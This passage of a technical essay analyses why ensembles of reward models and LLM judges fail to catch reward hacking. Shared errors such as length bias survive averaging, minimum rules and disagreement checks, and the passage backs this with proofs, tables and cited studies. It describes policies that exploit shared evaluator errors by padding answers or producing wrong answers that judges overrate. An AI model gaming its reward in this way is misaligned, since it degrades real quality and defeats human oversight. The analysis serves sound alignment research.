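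Alternatively, the members may have learned the preference from the labels, and optimisation merely amplified it. This is at least as plausible for length and copying, because the preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more. Gleave and Irving mention an earlier project with 60,000 human comparisons, in which the summarisation model learned to copy the opening sentences. The researchers on that project blamed labellers who, under time pressure, had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If the labels reflect such a shortcut, an ensemble will reproduce it even on answers that resemble the training data.

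The rival explanation fits the lists less well, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The reward models may have extrapolated from a related feature, such as the number of suggestions in an answer, and a policy that is rewarded for more suggestions will naturally write lists. Settling this would require scoring the same content with and without list formatting, which Eisenstein and colleagues did not do. Bharadwaj and colleagues later made roughly this comparison with newer reward models and language model judges, which chose the structured version 89.5% of the time.

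If extrapolation causes the error, collecting human labels on the policy's new, longer answers should correct the ensemble members. If the labels favour length, new labels from the same hurried labellers may repeat the error. In either case, the ensemble's scores do not show the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share.

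### No repetition with modern reward models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between pretrain and finetune ensembles with modern reward models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still relies on Eisenstein and colleagues for this comparison. They released all 15 of their pretrained models, so others can repeat the work on T5 cheaply. Repeating it with a current language model would mean pretraining that model several times, which few organisations would pay for just to get a more varied ensemble. The estimate of how much different pretraining seeds help therefore comes from one study of models with at most 3 billion parameters.

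In most recent studies of ensembles, the members share a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten scoring layers, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on a single Gemma model, so the ten members shared everything below the last layer. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) trained thousands of small models on the stored outputs of a language model and confirmed that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, but repeated the design of Coste and colleagues.

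*RewardUQ* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. It tests several methods, including ensembles of scoring layers and of low-rank adapters, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best in every case, and the model's size and initialisation mattered most. The larger models tended to be overconfident. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise found that ensembles and other common methods helped to identify reliable scores, but not consistently across datasets. This result is somewhat better than Gleave and Irving's, but neither 2026 paper tests whether different pretraining would improve the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* also did not optimise any policy, so its results provide little evidence about reward hacking.

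Newer evidence suggests that pretraining has lasting effects on reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They had the models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based model to words about love and relationships. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two models close together, and even then a gap remained between them and Qwen-based models.

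Reward models can also inherit a preference for their base model's writing. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared answers from eight language models and found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. All members of a finetune ensemble would share that bias.

These findings support the idea that varied pretraining makes an ensemble's errors more varied, but they do not show that it would help much with length bias. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, more preference data brought the two models closer together. This is desirable when pretraining caused the error, but not when the labels themselves favour longer answers.

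The nearest recent parallel to the failures of the T5 ensembles involves mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on these problems using the judgements of several language models instead of the correct answers. These evaluators were not reward models trained on human preferences. Combining several of them made the reward smoother than using one, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while the policy solved fewer problems correctly, so the policy had found wrong answers that the combined evaluators scored highly.

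## Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

Reward models that all overrate the same answer cannot correct each other, however many of them there are. To see how much error survives an average, write the score that member j gives to answer y as

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + c(x, y) + u_j(x, y)

Here q is the answer's quality, and b_j is the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt. The shared error is c, and the member-specific error is u_j. Afrin and Shihab use essentially this split, though they mostly keep c and u_j together as one error term. Averaging the scores of J members gives

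mean score = q + (average of the b_j) + c + (u₁ + … + u_J) / J

Averaging partly cancels the member-specific errors, but the shared error is in every member's score, so it stays in the average at full size. The constants do not affect which answer to a prompt has the highest mean score, so most of what follows can omit them.

The shared error, c, is what would remain after averaging an unlimited number of members built in the same way, so it depends on how developers build the ensemble. In a finetune ensemble, c includes the quirks of the pretrained model that all members start from. In a pretrain ensemble, those quirks differ between members and are part of the member-specific error, u_j. A length preference that comes from the labels is part of c in both cases. If members add different amounts of reward for the same padding, say between 0.7 and 0.9 points with an average of 0.8, the average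 is shared and only the deviations from it are member-specific.

### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

Let e_j = c + u_j be a member's total error, with variance s² across the possible answers to a prompt, and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. With J members there are J variances of size s² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρs². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

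Var(mean error) = (1/J²) · (J·s² + J(J − 1)·ρ·s²) = s² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

For J = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.68s². If the five members' errors were independent, it would be 0.2s². As J grows, 1/J goes to zero and the variance approaches ρs², so with ρ = 0.6 it never falls below 0.6s².

The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would reduce the variance equally:

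J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In the example this is 5/3.4, or 1.47. The table gives the effective number for other cases.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 25 | 3.05 | 1.62 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from five members to 25 adds 0.15 of an effective member, while keeping the original five and lowering the correlation to 0.3 adds 0.80.

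Survey statisticians have used this arithmetic since the 1960s, because five people from one household give an interviewer less information than five strangers do. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied it to decision makers who combine several estimates. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly. Afrin and Shihab don't claim the formula is new, but they apply it to real reward models, where a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

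A single correlation between members' errors combines all kinds of error, so it can obscure how little averaging reduces a particular kind. Suppose each member's error variance is 1, with 0.3 from a length preference that all members share exactly and 0.7 from independent errors. Then ρ is 0.3, and averaging five members reduces the total error variance as much as averaging 2.27 independent members would, but it does not reduce the length error at all.

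The correlation between the reward models' errors also depends on the answers being scored. If a policy starts to write answers of more varied length, and the standard deviation of the length error doubles, the variance of that error rises from 0.3 to 1.2. The total error variance is then 1.9, the correlation ρ is 0.63, and averaging the same five reward models reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.42 independent ones would. A correlation measured on ordinary answers may therefore overstate how well the ensemble protects against errors during optimisation.

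### A padded answer against a concise one

Variance describes the typical size of an error, but optimisation depends on which answer scores highest. Suppose a concise answer has quality 1.0 and a padded one has quality 0.6. Every reward model in the ensemble gives the padded answer an undeserved 0.8 points for its length, so its expected score is 1.4. Each model also makes an independent, normally distributed error on each answer with a standard deviation of 0.5.

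The padded answer leads by 0.4 on average. For a single reward model, the errors on the two answers give this lead a standard deviation of 0.5 · √2, about 0.71. Averaging J members divides the standard deviation by √J and leaves the lead alone, so

P(padded answer wins) = Φ(0.4 · √J / 0.71)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The last column of the table gives the average quality of the winning answer.

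| Members | Padded answer wins | Padded answer wins if there is no shared error | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

A single reward model still picks the better answer 29% of the time because its random errors sometimes offset the error it shares with the other models. Averaging twenty-five reward models removes most of the random error but leaves the shared error, so the ensemble almost always picks the worse answer.

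The two answers differ in quality by 0.4. A larger ensemble picks the concise answer more often if the shared error is smaller than this difference, and the padded answer more often if it is larger. If the shared error is exactly 0.4, an ensemble of any size is equally likely to pick either answer.

This pair is constructed to be unfavourable to ensembles. Over many answers, a shared error reverses only some comparisons, and averaging usually helps overall. Gao and colleagues worked out a mild case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Suppose both have a variance of 1 for a single reward model, and best-of-64 picks the answer. The table gives the average quality of that answer, relative to the policy's average answer, and how much its score overstates its quality.

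| Reward | Quality of the chosen answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Five, ρ = 0.6 | 1.81 | 1.23 |
| Unlimited number, ρ = 0.6 | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 2.14 | 0.43 |
| Perfect reward | 2.34 | 0 |

An ensemble of five correlated members reduces the overstatement of quality by about a quarter but raises quality itself by only 9%. Adding members without limit would raise quality by another 2 or 3%. Measuring only how far scores exceed quality will therefore make an ensemble look more useful for choosing answers than it is.

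### Why conservative rules pass the shared error on

If an error shifts every member's score by the same amount, it shifts the mean, median and minimum by that amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The full error therefore remains in the combined score under all four common rules, including the mean minus the standard deviation. Whether that rule or the minimum still picks the concise answer depends on how much the members disagree about each answer.

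In the example, the reward models disagree equally about both answers. The lowest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, so the minimum rule takes about 0.58 off each answer's score. The expected scores fall to 0.42 for the concise answer and 0.82 for the padded one, which still leads by 0.4. Subtracting the standard deviation takes about 0.42 off both scores and also leaves the lead at 0.4. The padded answer wins roughly 80% of the time under the minimum and 85% under the mean minus the standard deviation, compared with 90% under the mean. This slight improvement occurs only because the two rules give noisier scores than the mean. Both rules still do worse than a single reward model.

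For the penalty to cancel the lead, the members would have to disagree almost twice as much about the padded answer as about the concise one. Coste and colleagues saw something like this when PPO exploited one faulty member, because the other members did not share its error. A preference that all members learned from the same labels does not produce such disagreement. If short answers are rare in the training data, the members may even disagree more about the concise answer, in which case the penalty can increase the padded answer's lead.

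Theoretical work on the minimum rule often assumes that the rewards in an ensemble don't share errors. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives a reward from each policy in an ensemble and optimises the lowest, treating each reward as an independent estimate of the true one. If all the rewards include the same 0.8 points for padding, even the lowest may be too high.

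### Members with opposite length errors

Length errors partly cancel in the average if some members overrate long answers and others underrate them. Suppose three members add 0.8 points for length and two subtract 0.8. The table leaves out the other member-specific errors and adds a third answer, which has a quality of 1.5 and is long because it is more complete.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
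|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, quality 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded, quality 0.6 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.76 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Complete, quality 1.5 | 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

All three rules now reject the padded answer. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation also reject the complete answer, because they penalise every long answer on which the members disagree, whatever its quality. Only the mean ranks all three answers correctly, but it does so only when the errors are fairly balanced. With four members biased towards length and one against it, the padded answer has a mean score of 1.08 and ranks first, while the minimum still rejects it.

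An older result about ensembles, which Ueda and Nakano published in 1996, describes the gain from opposite errors. *DICE* (2021), a paper on making ensemble members more varied, sets it out. For a fixed input and a mean of J members, with each average taken over possible training runs,

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (average variance)/J + (1 − 1/J) · (average covariance)

A member's bias is the error that remains after averaging over its training runs. In the table, three members have a bias of 0.8 on a long answer and two have a bias of −0.8. The average bias is 0.16, which contributes 0.03 to the squared error. If all five biases were 0.8, the contribution would be 0.64. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) makes the same comparison in general terms. Under squared loss, the squared bias of the ensemble is the average squared bias of its members minus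 the spread of their biases, which is 0.61 here.

(Ueda and Nakano's formula averages over training runs for one answer, whereas the formula for the effective number of members averages over answers. A length bonus that every training run learns is therefore a bias in the former and a source of correlation in the latter.)

Some public reward models have opposite length errors. In the arithmetic test by Fein and colleagues, DeBERTa favoured padded answers and four newer models penalised them. Combining both kinds of model might bring the average length error on arithmetic closer to zero. It may not do so on chat, where most of the newer models had a weak positive length correlation. Ensemble members trained on one dataset with different seeds are unlikely to have opposite errors.

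### Shared error leaves no trace in the disagreement

Developers could try to detect shared errors before optimisation exploits them. The obvious signal is disagreement, which Afrin and Shihab measure as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The shared error is in each score and in the mean, so it vanishes when one subtracts the other. If c is independent of the u_j, the u_j are independent of each other with equal variance, and the members' constants for a prompt are equal, then

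expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Var(c) appears only in the second formula. The table compares three invented ensembles of five members.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

The members of ensembles A and B disagree equally, but the error in B's mean score has more than eight times the variance of the error in A's. C's members disagree far more than B's, but C's mean score is more accurate. A developer who discards answers on which the members disagree will lose many that C scored well enough and keep the padded answers that B scores too high.

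The result applies to error that all members share exactly. If their length bonuses differ slightly, the members disagree somewhat, as in the earlier example of an 80-word summary, but far too little to show how large the bonuses are. Differences between the members' constants for a prompt also add to the disagreement. Disagreement can still help find ambiguous prompts, or answers whose scores would change with more labels, because these problems involve member-specific error.

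### Why no analysis of the scores can find it

A cleverer statistic than disagreement might seem to be the remedy. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can work without further information. Take any function h(x, y) of the prompt and answer, and define a second account of the same scores in which quality is q + h and the shared error is c − h. Then

(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j

Every member's score is the same under both accounts, for every answer. Anything that researchers compute from the scores alone, including their correlations and their spread, is therefore the same too. (The theorem requires h to average zero over the candidate answers to a prompt, which only fixes the point from which quality is measured.)

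In one account of the padded-answer example, the padded answer has a quality of 0.6 and a shared error of 0.8. In the other, it has a quality of 1.4 and no shared error. The ensemble usually picks the worse answer if the first account is right, and the better one if the second is. Someone who reads the two answers can tell which account is right, but the scores fit both equally well, even with a thousand ensemble members.

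Length correlations have the same ambiguity, as the wine stain and Canberra answers showed, and averaging more members does not resolve it.

The proof makes almost no assumptions, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to assume more. Afrin and Shihab give the example of CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that infers quality and shared confounders from the scores of several evaluators. This works only if the scores have the structure that CARE assumes. Again, we cannot tell from the scores whether real length errors have that structure.

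The theorem also limits how much developers can gain by weighting the members unequally. If all members make the same error c, any weights that add up to one leave it at c. If two members give length bonuses of 0.8 and 0.4, weights of −1 and 2 would cancel the bonuses, but they would also multiply the variance of independent member-specific errors by five. However, developers can tell from the scores only that the bonuses differ by 0.4. Bonuses of 0.4 and 0 would produce the same difference, and the correct weights would then be 0 and 1. Developers need outside evidence about quality to choose between the two sets of weights.

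### Measuring shared error against an imperfect judge

Researchers usually measure shared error by comparing the ensemble's scores with those of a stronger evaluator outside it. Afrin and Shihab show that the evaluator's own mistakes distort this measurement. If the evaluator reports quality plus an error η, subtracting its score from member j's score leaves c + u_j − η, where c is the shared error and u_j is the member's own error. The −η term is the same for every member, so evaluator noise that is independent of the members' errors looks exactly like shared error. This noise adds its full variance to the estimated variance of the ensemble's mean error but does not change the disagreement between members.

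Noise in the evaluator inflates the estimated variance of an ensemble's mean error. In a simulation with four members whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, the true variance was 0.625, but evaluator noise with variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 raised the estimates to 0.871, 1.121 and 1.626. Two evaluators solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. Researchers measure the mean error against each evaluator separately and compute the covariance of the two results, which excludes the evaluators' noise. In the simulation, this gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

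The independence condition is hard to meet for length. As with the gold reward models, an evaluator that shares the members' preference for long answers hides that preference. Two language models that both favour long answers are not independent evaluators, even if different companies trained them. Independent noise makes the shared error look too large, while a shared length preference makes it look too small.

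### How overstatement grows with search

Afrin and Shihab's main theorem concerns best-of-n, with K for the number of candidates. It limits how far the score of the chosen answer can exceed its quality. Let z_k be the ensemble's mean error on candidate k, including the shared part. The theorem assumes that these errors average zero over the candidate distribution and are sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution. Formally, there is a number v, similar to a variance, such that for every t

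E[exp(t·z_k)] ≤ exp(t²v/2)

The proof exponentiates the largest error, because an exponential turns a question about a maximum into one about a sum:

exp(t · E[max z]) ≤ E[exp(t · max z)] ≤ E[exp(t·z₁)] + … + E[exp(t·z_K)] ≤ K · exp(t²v/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of K positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. The last one is the assumption. Taking logarithms and dividing by t > 0 gives E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2. This is smallest at t = √(2·log K/v), where it equals √(2·v·log K). The chosen answer's error cannot be larger than the largest error among the candidates, so

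average of (score − quality) for the chosen answer ≤ √(2 · v · log K)

plus the average of the members' constants for the prompt. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate is on average at most twice √(2·v·log K). To win, the chosen answer must make up for its lower quality with a larger error, and the difference between two errors cannot exceed the gap between the largest and the smallest. The members' constants cancel in this comparison.

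For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean error, so the formula for correlated members gives its value. With s² = 1, the bounds on overstatement are as follows.

| Candidates | One reward model | Five, ρ = 0.6 | Five, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| 256 | 3.33 | 2.75 | 1.49 |
| 65,536 | 4.71 | 3.88 | 2.11 |

Going from 16 to 256 candidates raises the bound by only 41%, so a modest reduction in variance allows a search over more candidates for the same bound. If a single reward model reaches a given bound with K candidates, an ensemble reaches it with K to the power J_eff. When K is 16, five members with a correlation of 0.6 reach that bound at 59 candidates, and five independent members would reach it at about a million.

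Actual errors may be much smaller than these upper limits. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, with 50,000 prompts for each pairing of size and correlation. The errors were normally distributed, so the assumptions held exactly. Average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and average loss of quality was at most 12% of its bound. The largest of K independent normal errors does grow as the square root of log K, but Afrin and Shihab do not claim that the chosen answer's overstatement or lost quality grows at that rate in general.

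Growing overstatement also need not mean falling quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how far true reward can rise. They labelled answers with a reward model of 70 billion parameters, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and optimised against the proxies. True reward grew roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and the KL divergence)

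where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-K the KL divergence is close to log K, so this is the same slow growth as in the bound on overstatement. It fits a picture in which optimisation selects among independent normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons. If quality and error both grow in this way, they keep the same shares of the score, and quality never falls.

The law also implies that increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises its theoretical ceiling by only about a tenth, if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. But the 70-billion-parameter model serves as the gold reward model here, so any consistent preference for length in its labels counts as quality. The results of Aouad and colleagues therefore describe only errors from scarce or noisy data.

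Afrin and Shihab's bound requires the candidates to come from a distribution on which the mean error averages zero, apart from the prompt's constant. The errors on different candidates need not be independent. An extension allows each new candidate in a search to depend on the earlier ones and their scores, provided the zero-average condition still holds at every step.

Reinforcement learning can easily break the condition. If the reward model overrates length, its average error rises as PPO lengthens the answers, so errors that averaged zero for the original policy no longer do for the new one. Afrin and Shihab say that their result gives no guarantee when a policy keeps adapting to its evaluators. The bound therefore applies to best-of-n with a fixed policy, and gives little assurance for the setting where summaries doubled in length under the T5 ensembles.

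### A proof that ensembles reach the ideal reward

A theorem published three months earlier seems much more favorable to ensembles. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging more reward models brings the policy's true reward closer to what the ideal reward would achieve. The gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models, so quadrupling that number halves the guaranteed upper bound on the gap. The researchers, who work at Apple, describe this as a theoretical justification for ensembles.

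The theorem concerns the exact optimal policy under a KL penalty. Its proof has three steps:

- The gain in true reward from optimising against any reward r equals a covariance, computed on the starting policy's answers, between the true reward and the weight exp(r/β)/Z that the optimal policy gives to each answer.
- Two rewards that are close to each other produce similar weights. The gap in true reward between the ideal policy and the trained one is therefore at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the ideal reward and the ensemble's reward.
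- The mean squared error of the ensemble is the average of the products of all pairs of members' errors. If the members are independent and each is right on average, the products for two different members average zero. Only the J squared errors remain, and dividing their sum by J² leaves s²/J.

The last step depends on assumptions that Monteiro Paes and colleagues state in section 4.2 and call mild. The ensemble members must be independent draws from one distribution, such as different training runs, and the average of that distribution must equal the ideal reward for every prompt and answer. All rewards must also stay within fixed limits.

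A shared length error violates the assumption about the average. If each member's error is c + u_j, two different members' errors multiply to c² on average instead of zero. With both parts averaged over the starting policy's answers, the calculation in their appendix becomes

mean squared error of the ensemble = (average of c²) + (average of u²)/J

The second term falls towards zero as before, and the first does not depend on J. The proof still works if we replace the ideal reward with q + c, the reward the members learn on average. As the ensemble grows without limit, the resulting policy therefore converges to the one that is optimal for q + c, at the same rate the theorem gives for the ideal reward.

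How bad that policy is depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the starting policy writes the concise and the padded answer equally often, so its average quality is 0.80. The table shows the average quality after optimisation.

| KL coefficient β | Ideal reward | Unlimited ensemble with the shared length error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

With the weaker penalty, the ensemble's policy pads 98% of its answers. In both rows, its quality is below that of the starting policy, so it meets even Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking. The same paper also gives an exact formula for the quality lost to reward errors at any penalty strength.

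The assumption still fails if the labels are also treated as random, on the grounds that different annotators might have made different mistakes. The members of an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same labels, so an accident of labelling affects all of them and they are no longer independent. And if annotators in general tend to favour length, the average over all possible groups of annotators still differs from the ideal reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list this restriction among their limitations and leave systematic bias to future work.

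Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee may be weak for an ensemble of practical size. The constant in the bound can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β if all rewards lie between −B and B. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that is nearly five billion. The actual gap may be far smaller, but the theorem does not show that five members make it small enough to be useful.

Their appendix also describes how length errors can arise when the labels contain no preference for length. Suppose a model writes some answers with step-by-step reasoning and others without it, and annotators compare reasoned answers only with each other and direct answers only with each other. Adding any constant to the scores of all the reasoned answers leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the data do not determine whether a long, reasoned answer should score above a short, direct one. Averaging will reduce the resulting error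 if the constant varies between ensemble members and is right on average, but not if the members' shared pretrained model biases them all towards the longer answers.

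## Tests of whether evaluators from different developers err together

The members of a finetune ensemble share a pretrained model. The members of a pretrain ensemble still share an architecture, a source of text and a set of preference labels. Members from different developers could differ in all of these, so errors shared by one developer's models might be absent from another's, and averaging would then reduce them.

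Most tests of this idea use prompted judges instead of reward models. A prompted judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4o, that is instructed to read a text and give a verdict. It has no scoring layer trained on preference data, so its errors may not match a reward model's. The tests also count errors of every kind, such as wrong facts and bad inferences, and hardly any measure length.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

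Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They did the same for 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

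When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time on Helm and 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Random choices among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time on Helm, where each question has four options, and 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most have ten. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

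Other benchmarks show the same pattern. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the chance level, to 100%. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

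This measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often they are wrong on the same question. This matters for reward models because preference data offers only two answers to choose from, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions and subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o, and let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities they give to the correct option. Then

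observed agreement = average over questions of the sum of p₁(o) · p₂(o) over all options

chance agreement = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · average of 1/(number of options − 1)

similarity = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and make the same mistake on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they agree on 80% instead, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A similarity of zero means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

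Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two benchmarks of difficult questions, similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. On Helm, their regression predicts that two models from different companies agree on 60% of the questions both get wrong if both have average accuracy, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

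Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this trend. Suppose that 3% of the questions on a four-option test have the wrong option marked as correct, and that two models otherwise err independently. If each model is right 60% of the time, the two agree on 36% of the questions that count as errors for both. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 73%, because most of their apparent joint errors are now questions that both answered correctly. Both measures treat such cases as shared mistakes. (Kim and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that some wrong options are closer to correct than others and so attract better models.)

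Shared mistakes also bias judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The effect also appeared with models from outside the judge's own family. A policy can therefore get undeserved credit from another developer's evaluator if the two make similar mistakes.

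### How many votes a mixed panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges fail on the same items. The judges were two models from OpenAI, two from Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In three of the four tests, they decided how two short texts relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and their majority label counted as correct. In the fourth, the judges chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each test had 1,000 items.

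Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros and correlated the lists. Independent judges have a correlation of zero however accurate they are, so the correlation needs no correction for accuracy. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and err independently, both are wrong on 9%. With a correlation of 0.39, the average on the first test, both are wrong on 17%. Putting the average correlation into the formula for the effective number of members gives the second row of the table.

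| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority accuracy if judges erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

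Even unrelated judges tend to fail together because some items are harder than others. To measure this effect, Kohli grouped the items by how much people had disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. On MNLI the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the correlation. The predictions in the last row also allow for this difficulty. However, the correction would miss items that are easy for people but hard for language models.

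The majority vote did worse than the best judge on three of the four tests and about equally well on the other. On the Colombian law benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to panels, because finding the best judge requires correct labels. A developer without labels may still be safer with a panel than with a judge picked at random.

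Using judges from more developers helped little. On MNLI, the error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same company and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three pairs with the most correlated errors were all from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of independent judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of that drop comes from having seven judges instead of nine, since seven judges with the original average correlation would have an effective number of 2.09. On RewardBench, the gap between same-company and different-company pairs was larger, at 0.11.

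The best available figures for actual reward models come from Afrin and Shihab. Their panel of four had two DeBERTa models from the OpenAssistant project, one based on Google's Gemma and one based on Mistral 7B. The panel's effective number of members was 1.56 on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from another. For pairs of DeBERTa models, it was between 1.09 and 1.16.

If the members have similar error variances, these figures correspond to average correlations of 0.52 to 0.56 in the panel of four and 0.72 to 0.83 in the DeBERTa pairs. This suggests that mixing model families made errors somewhat less correlated. But Afrin and Shihab tested only one panel of four and no pair from different families, so they withdrew an earlier claim about same-family and cross-family panels.

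The absolute level of these correlations is also doubtful because Afrin and Shihab had no correct scores for the answers and measured every member's error against another reward model, based on Llama. Random errors in that reference model look like errors that all four members share. In the first of the two runs, the members' average error variance was about 1.70 and the variance of the mean error was 1.09. If random errors in the reference contributed 0.5 to each, removing them would leave 1.20 and 0.59 and raise the effective number from 1.56 to 2.0.

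A contribution of that size is plausible. In a separate check, Afrin and Shihab compared two possible reference models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school arithmetic and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where length bias is a greater concern than in arithmetic.

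### Selecting and training with several evaluators

In their second audit, Afrin and Shihab avoided the problem of the reference model by using arithmetic problems from GSM8K, whose answers a program can check. A language model with 360 million parameters attempted each of 320 problems 32 times, and five reward models scored the attempts. The researchers used 200 of the problems to fit and calibrate the rules for combining the scores, then used the other 120 to test how often the attempt with the highest combined score was correct.

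| Rule | Test problems with a correct chosen attempt |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the members' error covariance | 10.8% |

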